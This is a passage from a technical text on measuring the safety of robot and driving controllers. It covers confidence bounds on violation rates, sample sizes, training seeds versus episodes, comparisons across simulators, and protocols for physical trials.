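Violations occurred in 8 of the 80 completed episodes (10%) and in 23% of all episodes. A reader can calculate both percentages from the four counts and see that most violations occurred in failed attempts.

The definition of completion also needs checking. In a test of robot arms, *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 scenarios registered success after about 0.3 seconds, before the controller had done anything meaningful. A controller that did nothing would have succeeded in 2.5% of scenarios. Running such a controller through the whole test is an easy way to find these errors.

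### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller completes *n* episodes without a violation. If the true probability of a violation is *p* and the episodes are independent, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

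| Episodes without a violation | Violation probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

Ten clean runs are compatible with a controller that fails one time in four. Showing that the failure probability is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and by the same calculation, testing for events as rare as road deaths requires driving enormous distances.

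Once there are some violations, testers need an interval around the observed rate. The textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, breaks down near zero. With no violations it gives 0 ± 0, which claims certainty after any number of runs. The Wilson interval behaves better:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

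Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists Wilson intervals of 0 to 28% with no events and 2% to 40% with one event. The 28% differs from the 26% above because the Wilson interval is approximate and two-sided, while the earlier bound is exact and gives only an upper limit on the rate. A report should state which method it uses.

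All these figures assume that the episodes are independent draws from the conditions of interest. Running one fixed scenario 1,000 times in a deterministic simulator gives only one observation. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory, each job starts from the state the previous one left, so jobs within a run are not independent. The analysis has to treat each run as one observation or account for the dependence. The count must also restart whenever the developers change the controller, because results from the old version may not hold for the new one.

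### Telling two controllers apart

Comparing two controllers takes more episodes than most people expect. The usual approximation for the number needed per controller is

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the controllers are equally safe. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. For rates of 5% and 10%, the result is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 episodes per controller. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 per controller. With 50 episodes each, a test would detect the difference between 5% and 10% less than one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the controllers are equally safe.

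Small tests are still common. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), studies of robotic hands typically report 10 to 20 physical trials per condition without confidence intervals. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, uses ten episodes per task and reports that this leaves a success rate near 50% uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences below 10 points.

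Running both controllers on the same scenarios can reduce the number of test runs needed. The comparison then depends only on scenarios where exactly one controller has a violation. Distinguishing violation rates of 5% and 10% still takes about 430 scenarios if the two controllers' violations are unrelated, but about 150 are enough if the worse controller has a violation in every scenario where the safer one does. This reduction depends on the simulator reproducing each scenario exactly. Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive could reuse a map but change its traffic, so they fixed the traffic and restarted the simulator for each episode. They could not match episodes in Bullet-Safety-Gym because the scenario seed had no effect.

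Testers may also want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Checking an ordinary significance test after every few episodes, and stopping when it succeeds, produces too many false alarms. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, solve this with a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of episodes, one per controller, they update it:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X \times \bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr)$$

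The results $r_1$ and $r_0$ of the new and old controllers lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight chosen before each pair. If the new controller is no better, the score is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can stop at 20 and conclude that the new controller is better, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. For example, $r$ could be 1 for an episode without a violation and 0 otherwise, with ξ fixed at 0.5. Each pair in which only the old controller has a violation then multiplies the score by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row would end the test. The score stays the same after a pair in which both controllers have the same result.

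Graded results can reduce the number of runs further. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed five simulated robot-arm comparisons with a limit of 2,000 runs. Their method used 1,488 runs when it scored only success or failure, and 598 when it scored partial progress. On physical robots, with a limit of 500, it used 388 and 286 runs respectively. A graded cost might similarly reduce the runs needed for safety tests, but a test on mean cost would rank the erratic controller above the steady one.

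### Why episodes do not replace training seeds

Someone deciding whether to install a particular controller needs to test it over many episodes. A thousand episodes can establish how often that controller has violations, but they cannot show how often its training method produces controllers that safe, because training again with another seed gives a different controller. Anyone recommending the method therefore needs many training runs as well.

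For *S* training seeds with *E* test episodes each, the standard error of the average violation rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{S E}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ measures how much the controllers' true rates differ and $\sigma_w$ how much episodes differ for the same controller. More episodes shrink only the second term. Suppose a method's controllers have violation rates that average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points:

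| Controllers | Episodes each | Total episodes | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 3.2 |

Spreading the same 500 episodes over ten controllers cuts the error by almost two thirds. Running ten times as many episodes on those ten controllers barely reduces it further. A tester with only one controller would not notice the problem, because treating its 500 episodes as independent gives an estimated error of about 1.8 points.

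To obtain an interval that reflects both sources of variation, the tester can use a bootstrap that resamples whole training runs:

1. For each trained controller, keep all its test episodes together.
2. From the *S* controllers trained by the first method, draw *S* at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the second method.
3. Calculate the difference between the two methods' violation rates in this draw.
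4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Tetteh and Fleming used this procedure to compare PPO-Lagrangian with their confidence-weighted version on the hardest MetaDrive setting, with ten seeds per method and 50 episodes per seed. The catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, a reduction of 12.2 points (interval 3.2 to 21.8). Treating all 500 episodes per method as independent would have given a far too narrow interval of about 7 to 18. When they trained their own method a second time with the same settings, the catastrophe rate on the four seeds shared by both sets of runs differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the improvement.

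With very few seeds, even a bootstrap by seed is unreliable, because three controllers allow only ten distinct resamples. On the easiest MetaDrive setting, where Tetteh and Fleming had three seeds per method, the bootstrap indicated that their method was worse by between 5.3 and 35.3 points. A permutation test is more cautious. It measures how often shuffling the method labels among the six controllers would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. There are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, even if every controller from one method is worse than every controller from the other. With five seeds for one method and three for the other, the minimum is 1/56.

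To find how many seeds CRAX needs, Tomilin and his co-authors trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. On some of the harder tasks, it was still around ±30% with ten seeds. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

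The number of seeds also limits how precisely we can predict the outcome of another training run. If all ten controllers trained with a method meet the cost limit, the Wilson interval for the probability that a new one will do so is 72% to 100%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) applies the same calculation to a different outcome with 50 seeds, where success on all 50 gives an interval of 92.9% to 100%.

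Benchmarks with many tasks need a further correction. If there are no real differences in 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends adjusting for the number of comparisons, for instance with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by that number. With 20 comparisons, each would have to be significant at the 0.25% level, which is impossible with three seeds per method.

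In simulation, training takes nearly all the compute. Each CRAX controller trained for 500 million steps, and its 128 test episodes would add less than 0.03% to that even at 1,000 steps each. A simulated study can therefore run hundreds of test episodes for every controller and should use the rest of its compute for training runs with different random seeds.

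## Comparing results from different simulators

Running more episodes and training seeds makes a result more certain, but only for the simulator that produced it. Many papers therefore add a second or third simulator and call the test cross-platform. The term is used for two designs that measure different things.

In a method comparison, researchers use the same algorithm to train a new controller in each simulator. If PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit in both Safety-Gymnasium and MetaDrive, that would be evidence that the algorithm works on more than one kind of task, but not that any particular controller does, because the Point robot and the car have different controllers.

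In a controller comparison, researchers run one finished controller in several simulators. If the results differ by more than chance, at least one simulator misrepresents how the controller would behave on a real machine. This design is more useful for deciding whether to install a controller, but harder to arrange, because every simulator must supply the same inputs and accept the same commands. A MetaDrive controller that expects 240 range readings cannot run in CARLA until an engineer writes an adapter that produces them, and a mistake in the adapter would look like a difference between the simulators.

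### Why cost totals cannot be averaged

A controller that violates a constraint on 2.5% of its steps averages 25 violations in a 1,000-step episode but 12.5 in a 500-step episode. If both simulators use a limit of 25 violations per episode, the one with 500-step episodes allows violations on 5% of steps. A tester who wants the same strictness in both has to halve the limit for the shorter episodes.

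The length of a simulation step also matters. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, ran MetaDrive and CARLA at 10 steps per second, and a driving test built on the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V) at 30. The table compares two invented 100-second drives at those rates. In one, the car spends 2.5 seconds in violation and every step during that time counts. In the other, the car crashes three times and each crash counts once.

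| | 10 steps per second | 30 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the drive | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2.5 seconds in violation: total cost | 25 | 75 |
| 2.5 seconds in violation: cost per step | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Three crashes: total cost | 3 | 3 |
| Three crashes: cost per step | 0.003 | 0.001 |

When every step in violation counts, only the constraint cost per step is comparable across simulators, and when each violation event counts once, only the total is. The tester therefore has to know the counting rule before converting results.

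Converting a rate into an episode total also assumes that cost builds up steadily. The planner in *SafeDreamer* relies on this assumption when it evaluates a possible plan: it predicts the total cost of the next few steps, divides by the number of steps and multiplies by the episode length. With ten-step plans and 1,000-step episodes, a single step in a hazard would give an estimated cost of roughly 100 per episode, even if that were the only violation in the episode. No conversion works if one test ends each episode at the first violation and the other lets it continue.

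Averaging raw costs across simulators gives most of the weight to whichever one produces the largest numbers. Averaging normalised costs removes that problem, but it can hide a broken limit, as it did for CDT in the MetaDrive tests. In this invented example, the limit is 25 in Safety-Gymnasium and 1 in MetaDrive:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in Safety-Gymnasium | 30 | 24 |
| Cost in MetaDrive | 0.5 | 3 |
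| Average cost | 15.25 | 13.5 |
| Average normalised cost | 0.85 | 1.98 |
| Limits met | MetaDrive only | Safety-Gymnasium only |

Method B looks safer on average cost and method A on average normalised cost, but each broke one of the two limits. The last row is the fairest summary. A report can also rank the methods within each simulator, since changing the unit of cost does not change their order. But ranks don't show the size of the differences, and a tenth of a unit can decide whether a method passes, as it did in CRAX, so a report should give the raw costs alongside ranks and pass/fail results.

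### Methods retrained in several simulators

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new method, IP3O, in several suites. Like P3O, it penalises costs above the limit, but it also gives a small bonus for staying below it:

$$\text{penalty}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

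Here *x* is the estimated amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and a negative penalty is a bonus. The setting α caps the bonus. With α = 0.5, a controller 0.5 below the limit gets a bonus of 0.32 and one 5 below it gets 0.50, so a controller gains little by staying ten times as far below the limit.

The team compared IP3O with plain PPO and eight constrained methods on three groups of tasks, with a cost limit of 25 throughout:

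| Tasks | α | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 0.5 | Lowest overall | Higher than most; FOCOPS and another method earned more with two robots but broke the limit |
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 0.1 | Frequent, slightly above the best rival | Competitive or higher, especially on Goal |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 1.0 | Lowest overall | Slightly reduced |

IP3O seems to become less safe in the navigation tasks, but α also changed between groups of tasks. When Hazra and colleagues lowered α to 0.1 on two of the velocity tasks, reward rose and violations became frequent there too. The navigation result may therefore come from the value of α rather than the simulator. To separate the two effects, a study would have to fix α or choose it by the same rule everywhere. The shared limit of 25 is also not equally strict everywhere, because the velocity tasks have episodes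 of different lengths.

In the MetaDrive test, ten cars, each using IP3O, shared an intersection or a parking lot. Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with multi-agent versions of PPO and P3O. They report the cars' combined reward, which was similar for all three methods, but not the cost. Any crash ended the evaluation run, so crashes would have reduced the reward, but the reward doesn't show how often they happened. The paper's evidence on violations therefore comes only from Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym.

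P3O's ranking also varies between studies. Its rewards were mediocre in the velocity tasks here, but in CRAX it won more often than any other method. Training lasted 2.5 million steps here and 500 million in CRAX, so the change of simulator may not be the reason for the difference.

Peng and colleagues tested proxy value propagation, a method that learns from a person who watches the car drive and takes over when it does something wrong. The method gives the person's action a value of +1 and the action the controller would have taken a value of −1. It then spreads these values to other steps, so that the controller learns to choose actions that lead towards approved behaviour. The method uses no reward from the simulator.

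The table shows the share of test drives that reached the destination for each of the seven methods the team tested in both MetaDrive and CARLA. TD3 is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Behaviour cloning imitates recorded human driving.

| Method | Learns from | MetaDrive | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | Human takeovers | 85.7% | 73% |
| TD3 | Reward | 70% | 0% |
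| PPO | Reward | 69% | 0% |
| IWR | Human takeovers | 46.5% | 60% |
| HACO | Human takeovers | 13.9% | 40% |
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded driving | 7.3% | 20% |
| HG-DAgger | Human takeovers | 4.5% | 47% |

Proxy value propagation came first in both simulators, but the order below it changed a great deal. Seven methods make 21 pairs, one of which (TD3 and PPO) tied in CARLA. Of the other 20, ten kept their order and ten reversed it, as two unrelated rankings would on average. The four methods that learn from takeovers were more consistent, since only HACO and HG-DAgger swapped places.

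The MetaDrive and CARLA experiments differed in more than the simulator. The controllers received a list of measurements in MetaDrive but an overhead image in CARLA. The people training them used a keyboard in MetaDrive and a steering wheel in CARLA. The input device alone can make a large difference. In MetaDrive, HACO succeeded in 0% of drives after training with a gamepad, 13.9% with a keyboard and 35.5% with a wheel. The team tested the controllers on new scenes in MetaDrive but in the training town in CARLA. Several of the takeover methods have no reported spread between runs, so their ranking may be partly due to chance.

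In GTA V, Peng and colleagues compared proxy value propagation only with TD3. TD3 eventually did about as well, but needed 300,000 steps instead of 20,000. A reader would conclude from this test alone that TD3 is slow, or from the CARLA results alone that it doesn't work.

The team reports violations only for MetaDrive, so the three simulators together support a claim about completing drives and not one about safety. Even in MetaDrive, the safety result depends on the measure:

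| | Proxy value propagation | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Test drives completed | 85.7% | 70% |
| Cost per test drive | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Total cost in training | 77 | 1,740 |
| Training steps | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Training cost per 1,000 steps | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Proxy value propagation had less than a twentieth of TD3's total cost in training because it finished sooner, although its cost per step was slightly higher. The total matters if a person is in the car, because it determines how many dangerous events that person experiences. The finished controller had almost twice TD3's cost per drive, although it also completed more drives. Peng and colleagues describe these costs as numbers of crashes, but their appendix assigns a cost to every step of contact, so a long scrape may have counted many times.

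### The same system in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) ran the same finished system, PeVi, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PeVi uses a camera and a distance sensor to warn the driver about people in front of the car. The team built nearly the same scene in both simulators, a straight street with one pedestrian crossing from the right, and removed buildings and shadows to reduce the differences between the two versions.

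A search program then looked for dangerous scenarios by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. It favoured scenarios in which the pedestrian came close to the car or to the area that PeVi monitors. The team ran 40 searches in each of PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, which gave 400 scenarios per simulator. They counted a safety violation when the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian whom PeVi had failed to detect. A near miss meant a gap of 1 m or less, or a time to collision of 0.5 s or less.

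The totals looked reassuringly similar, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The team then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator:

| | PreScan scenarios, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC scenarios, rerun in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Original violations | 229 | 236 |
| Violations that recurred | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| New violations | 38 | 0 |
| Scenarios with a changed verdict | 189 of 400 (47%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |

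The simulators agreed on nearly all of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios when these were rerun in PreScan, but on only slightly more than half of the PreScan scenarios rerun in Pro-SiVIC. A disagreement rate therefore depends on the scenarios as well as the simulators, and it should be measured by rerunning each simulator's scenarios in the other. These rates also come from scenarios that a program selected for being dangerous, so they may not hold for ordinary traffic.

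Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, even though their starting positions and speeds were the same. In the other 45, PeVi detected a pedestrian that it had missed in PreScan. PeVi only issues warnings, so a missed detection could not change the car's path. With a controller that brakes or steers, a small difference early in the drive could grow.

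In both simulators, every scenario in which the car drove at 72 km/h or more ended in a violation, but the other patterns differed, such as which walking directions were most dangerous. When the team reran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the pedestrian's smallest distance from PeVi's warning area changed by 1 m or less in 87% of cases, but the lowest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%. One reason is that PeVi records a time to collision of 4 seconds whenever the sensor does not detect the pedestrian, so a missed reading looks like a safe gap. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and choosing measures that depend less on how each one works internally.

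Repeated runs of the same scenario in one simulator can also give different results. Pro-SiVIC sent its sensor data to PeVi as a stream of messages, and PeVi's software missed about a fifth of them because it was too slow. A lost message could have contained data from the moment of closest approach, so the team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result. Similar effects may explain why identical entries to the CARLA Leaderboard got different scores. Before comparing two simulators, a tester should run each scenario several times in each one. If repeated runs in one simulator give different results on 5% of scenarios, a 6% disagreement with another simulator is little evidence that the two differ.

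### Does combining simulators help?

Borg and his co-authors had no third result to show which simulator was right. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) had one in *Two is Better Than One*, although it came from another simulation. They wanted to predict when a one-sixteenth-scale electric car would leave its lane. Their reference was a digital twin, a simulator built to copy one particular vehicle, and they tested whether two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, could predict failures in the twin.

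Researchers used two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, to test three neural networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle. Each network had one version that used the simulators' own images and another that used images altered to look real. A search program generated thousands of winding roads, which the researchers grouped by features such as the number of bends and the sharpest curve. For each group, they calculated the share of drives in each simulator in which the car left its lane, then multiplied the two shares to get a combined prediction.

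The table shows how closely each prediction matched the failure rates in the twin. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match in pattern, and 0 would be no relationship:

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2, altered | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
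| Chauffeur, altered | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, altered | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combined prediction was the best in four of the six cases, but two of those leads were 0.01 or less, and in the last row it was worse than either simulator alone. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in failure rates. When the team used the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane instead of the failure rate, BeamNG alone correlated better with the twin's failures than the combination did for all six networks, though the combination still beat Udacity every time. Combining the simulators therefore protects a tester who doesn't know which one is worse, but it sometimes predicts failures less well than the better simulator alone.

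The networks had trained on images from all three simulators, including the twin. That makes the task easier than predicting what a controller will do on a machine it has never encountered.

Biagiola and colleagues call multiplying the two simulators' failure rates conservative because the product is high only when both rates are high. This reduces false alarms. In one group of roads with three bends, Udacity produced failures but BeamNG and the twin did not, and the combined prediction was correctly zero. In a safety test, however, multiplication can understate the risk. If the car leaves its lane on every drive in one simulator and never in the other, the product is zero, even if the failures reflect a real hazard that only the first simulator models. If both simulators show a failure rate of 50%, the product is 25%. Someone screening a controller before a physical trial should keep the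 higher of the two rates and investigate the difference.

### When agreement is weak evidence

If simulators' errors are unrelated, agreement between them is a sign that a result will also hold in reality. Suppose each of two simulators misses 20% of the situations in which the real car would fail. Both will miss the same situation only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but up to 20% of the time if the misses have a common cause. At 20%, the second simulator catches no failures that the first one missed.

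Biagiola and his co-authors found a case in which two simulators' inaccuracies offset each other. When the Dave-2 network worked from altered images, its steering errors were smaller in BeamNG than in the twin and larger in Udacity, so combining the two simulators' results gave a distribution closer to the twin's than either gave alone. If both simulators had underestimated the steering errors, the combined results would have underestimated them too.

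Simulators often share omissions. For example, none of the three driving tests of proxy value propagation requires the controller to recognise objects. In MetaDrive and GTA V, the controller receives measurements of its surroundings. In CARLA, it receives a view from above with separate layers for different kinds of content, which no camera on a car could provide. A controller could succeed in all three and still fail to notice a pedestrian at dusk. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym use different physics engines, so agreement between them is some evidence that a result does not depend on how one engine treats contact. But simulated sensors in both give the robot clean information about obstacles, so agreement does not show whether the result would hold with poor sensing.

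Simplifying scenes to make a comparison fair can limit how far its results apply. Borg and his co-authors removed buildings and shadows, and Biagiola and his co-authors gave every simulator the same empty two-lane road with clear markings on a green plane. These choices make it easier to attribute a disagreement to the simulators themselves, but agreement on an empty road does not show that the simulators would agree in traffic, in rain or on roads with worn markings.

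A tester can find omissions that all the simulators share by listing what each one leaves out, such as sensor noise, delays between command and movement, tyre grip and unpredictable people, and comparing the lists. Another simulator is worth adding if it models something they all omit. If no simulator does, the tester needs a physical trial. That trial should also include scenarios on which the simulators disagree, because at least one of the predictions must be wrong.

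## Testing on physical robots

A physical trial can include effects that all of a study's simulators omit, but each platform covers only some of them. Flying a small drone, for example, exposes the controller to real air currents and radio delays, but it doesn't test onboard vision if cameras on the walls measure the drone's position.

| Platform | Physical effects in the test | What the usual set-up leaves out |
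|---|---|---|
| Small race car | Tyre slip, steering delay, falling battery voltage | The weight and braking distance of a full-size car |
| Wheeled robot | Wheel slip, noisy range readings, errors in its estimated position | High speeds |
| Quadrotor | Air disturbances, radio delay, differences between motors | Perception, if external cameras supply positions |
| Legged robot | Slipping feet, impacts, a shaking camera | Serious falls, if a harness holds the robot |
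| Robot arm | Contact forces, friction, objects that bend or slip | People in the workspace |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Computing time and rounding errors on the real vehicle computer | Real motion and, often, real sensors |

A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects a real vehicle computer to a simulated car. It is a cheap way to check that a controller still works on the processor it will use on the road. However, if the simulation pauses until each command arrives, a slow computer has no effect on the result.

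A physical platform can differ from its simulator in several ways at once. For learned quadrotor controllers, *AirGym* (2025) lists errors in the model of the drone's motion, controller biases and differences in visual input, especially in fast, agile flight.

### Recording a violation without a simulator

A simulator can output a cost at each step because it stores the exact position of every object. On hardware, the tester has to detect contact directly or infer it from measured positions.

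Motion capture uses cameras around the room to track markers on the robot, often to within a few millimetres. Software then calculates the robot's distance from each obstacle or the edge of the permitted area. The software needs a model of the robot's shape because the cameras track the markers, not the robot's outer surface. The system can also miss brief contacts that happen between readings. At 30 readings per second, a drone flying at 2 m/s moves almost 7 cm from one reading to the next.

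A bumper switch detects contact directly, but only on the part of the robot it covers. Many robot arms instead measure the torque in each joint. Software subtracts the torque that the arm's motion should require, and a large remainder suggests that the arm is pressing on something. A low threshold for this remainder causes false alarms during fast movements, when the prediction is least accurate, while a high one misses light touches. Torque readings also give a rough estimate of the contact force.

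A robot's own estimate of its position needs no extra equipment, but it can fail when the controller does. If a robot drives into a chair because it misjudged its position, its log may show a clear path. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested a four-legged robot in real rooms and found that some of its recorded paths passed through obstacles. They also counted a run as a success if the robot's estimate put it at the target, even if its recorded path stopped short.

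People can judge contact by watching the run or a video of it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a large study of robot arms, evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical runs. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases, and with the answers to individual questions in 6.25%. Errors of that size hardly matter when comparing success rates of 50% and 70%, but they could make a violation rate of 1% too uncertain to be useful.

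All these methods can miss violations and report others that did not happen. If a controller violates the constraint in a share *p* of its runs, the expected recorded rate is

$$\text{recorded rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where *s* is the share of real violations that the method detects and *f* is the share of clean runs in which it gives a false alarm. Suppose *p* is 2%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 3%. The recorded rate is 4.7%, more than double the true rate, and about three in five of the recorded violations are false.

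A tester can estimate *s* and *f* by staging contacts and close passes before the trial, then solve the equation for *p*. Watching the video of every flagged run removes false alarms but doesn't find missed violations, so the tester should also check a random sample of the unflagged runs. Missed violations also weaken the evidence from a clean record: if a sensor misses one violation in five, 50 runs with no flagged violations are compatible with a violation probability of up to 7.3%, compared with 5.8% for a sensor that misses none.

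### Counting interventions

Someone usually stands by with a stop button during a physical trial. If they press it before the robot hits anything, nobody knows whether the robot would have avoided the obstacle, so it is safest to report stops separately. In 50 runs with 2 collisions and 6 stops, the violation rate without the operator would have been between 4% and 16%. The tester should also write down beforehand when to press the button, for instance when the robot is within 20 cm of an obstacle and still approaching it, because a nervous operator can otherwise make a controller look worse than it is.

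A stricter rule counts every safety stop as a failure and allows no help during a scored run. The operator may repeat a run only if an unrelated hardware fault spoils it. That exception is reasonable, but a report should list the repeated runs, because the controller may have caused a fault that looks unrelated, for example by moving an arm so violently that its motors overheat.

In one common training method, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the robot learns from the correction. Counting these takeovers is a poor substitute for a separate test, because the count also depends on how patient the person is. *Mulligan* (2026) tested its controllers separately instead of treating each takeover as a failure, partly because evenly spread starting positions give a less noisy estimate of the success rate.

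Interventions by a safety filter should be treated differently from those by an operator, because the filter will remain in place after deployment. If the filter prevents a collision, the complete system, including the filter, has avoided a violation. The report should give both the number of commands the filter changed and the number of runs it prevented from finishing.

### A protocol for the trial

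Batteries drain, motors warm up and the light changes over a day of testing. If one controller has all its runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, these changes can look like a difference in safety. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator ran every controller from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position. Any gradual change then affects all the controllers about equally.

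Nobody can return a physical scene to exactly the same state. *CLIFT* (2026) found this with humanoid robots, and used the same 5 to 10 fixed layouts per task for every controller. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a screen laid the camera's current view over a picture of the intended scene so that the evaluator could move each object into place. The reset rules for a safety test should also specify how far an obstacle may be from its mark, since a 2 cm difference can affect whether a robot touches it.

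Where possible, the operator should not know which controller is running, especially if the same person decides when to stop the robot. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), the operator saw only an anonymous label, and the order of the controllers changed from one layout to the next. *Mulligan* mixed the starting positions for all controllers into one shuffled list and kept the operator blind even during training data collection. Blinding can still fail if a controller behaves recognisably, such as by hesitating when its filter takes over. A written definition of contact leaves less room for bias in those cases.

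The rules must specify when a run ends. In the robot-arm study, controllers succeeded at turning a mug the right way up more often on the physical robot than in simulation. The simulation stopped after a fixed time, but a person decided when to end each physical run. When the researchers cut the physical runs off at the simulation's time limit, the success rate fell to a level similar to the simulation's. In a safety test, extra time can make the results worse, because the robot has more chances to hit something.

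The tester must also decide when to stop testing, either after a fixed number of trials or with a sequential test that allows early stopping. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that compares controllers in 10 to 50 trials and can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%. If the tester instead stops after a set number of crashes to protect the robot, the crash rate needs a correction. Dividing crashes by trials overestimates the rate on average, because testing always ends on a crash. Leaving out the last trial removes this bias. For example, if testing stops at the third crash and that crash happens on trial 5, the corrected estimate is 2/4, or 50%, instead of 3/5.

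Finally, the tester should publish every run in order, with its layout, outcome, interventions and, ideally, video. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* reports 420 physical runs, in which five controllers each ran three times on each of 28 layouts. It also discloses that the team dropped five other layouts because it could not reproduce them reliably. The team did this before scoring, which is much easier to justify than dropping layouts after seeing the results.

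### Experiments from 2021 to 2024

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested a driving controller on a hardware-in-the-loop rig. Their method, SSAC, warns the controller of danger before a collision happens. It calculates a safety index from the gap *d* to another vehicle and the rate $\dot d$ at which that gap changes:

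$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min}^{\,2} - d^{\,2} - k\,\dot d$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest permitted gap, and σ and *k* are settings. A positive index means danger. With σ = 0.04, *k* = 1 and a minimum gap of 3 m, a car 5 m away has an index of −5.96 if the gap is closing at 10 m/s and +1.04 if it is closing at 17 m/s. The controller learns to keep the index at or below zero, and to lower it when it is positive.

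Ma and colleagues trained the controller in a simulation of a real intersection, converted it to run on a vehicle computer, and had that computer drive the simulated car. They show two left turns in which SSAC avoided an oncoming vehicle. In one it braked slightly and passed the vehicle, and in the other it waited. A CPO controller did not slow down, turned later than SSAC and crashed. They also added noise to the controller's inputs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 m in other vehicles' positions, and report that the safety constraint still held.

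These are selected episodes, and the paper gives no number of trials or violation rate for the hardware stage. The test therefore shows that the controller runs on the computer, but not how often the car crashes. The claim of zero violations also needs qualifying, because about 0.5% of steps still incurred a cost at the end of training. The team attributes this to simulated cars driving into the tested car after it had stopped.

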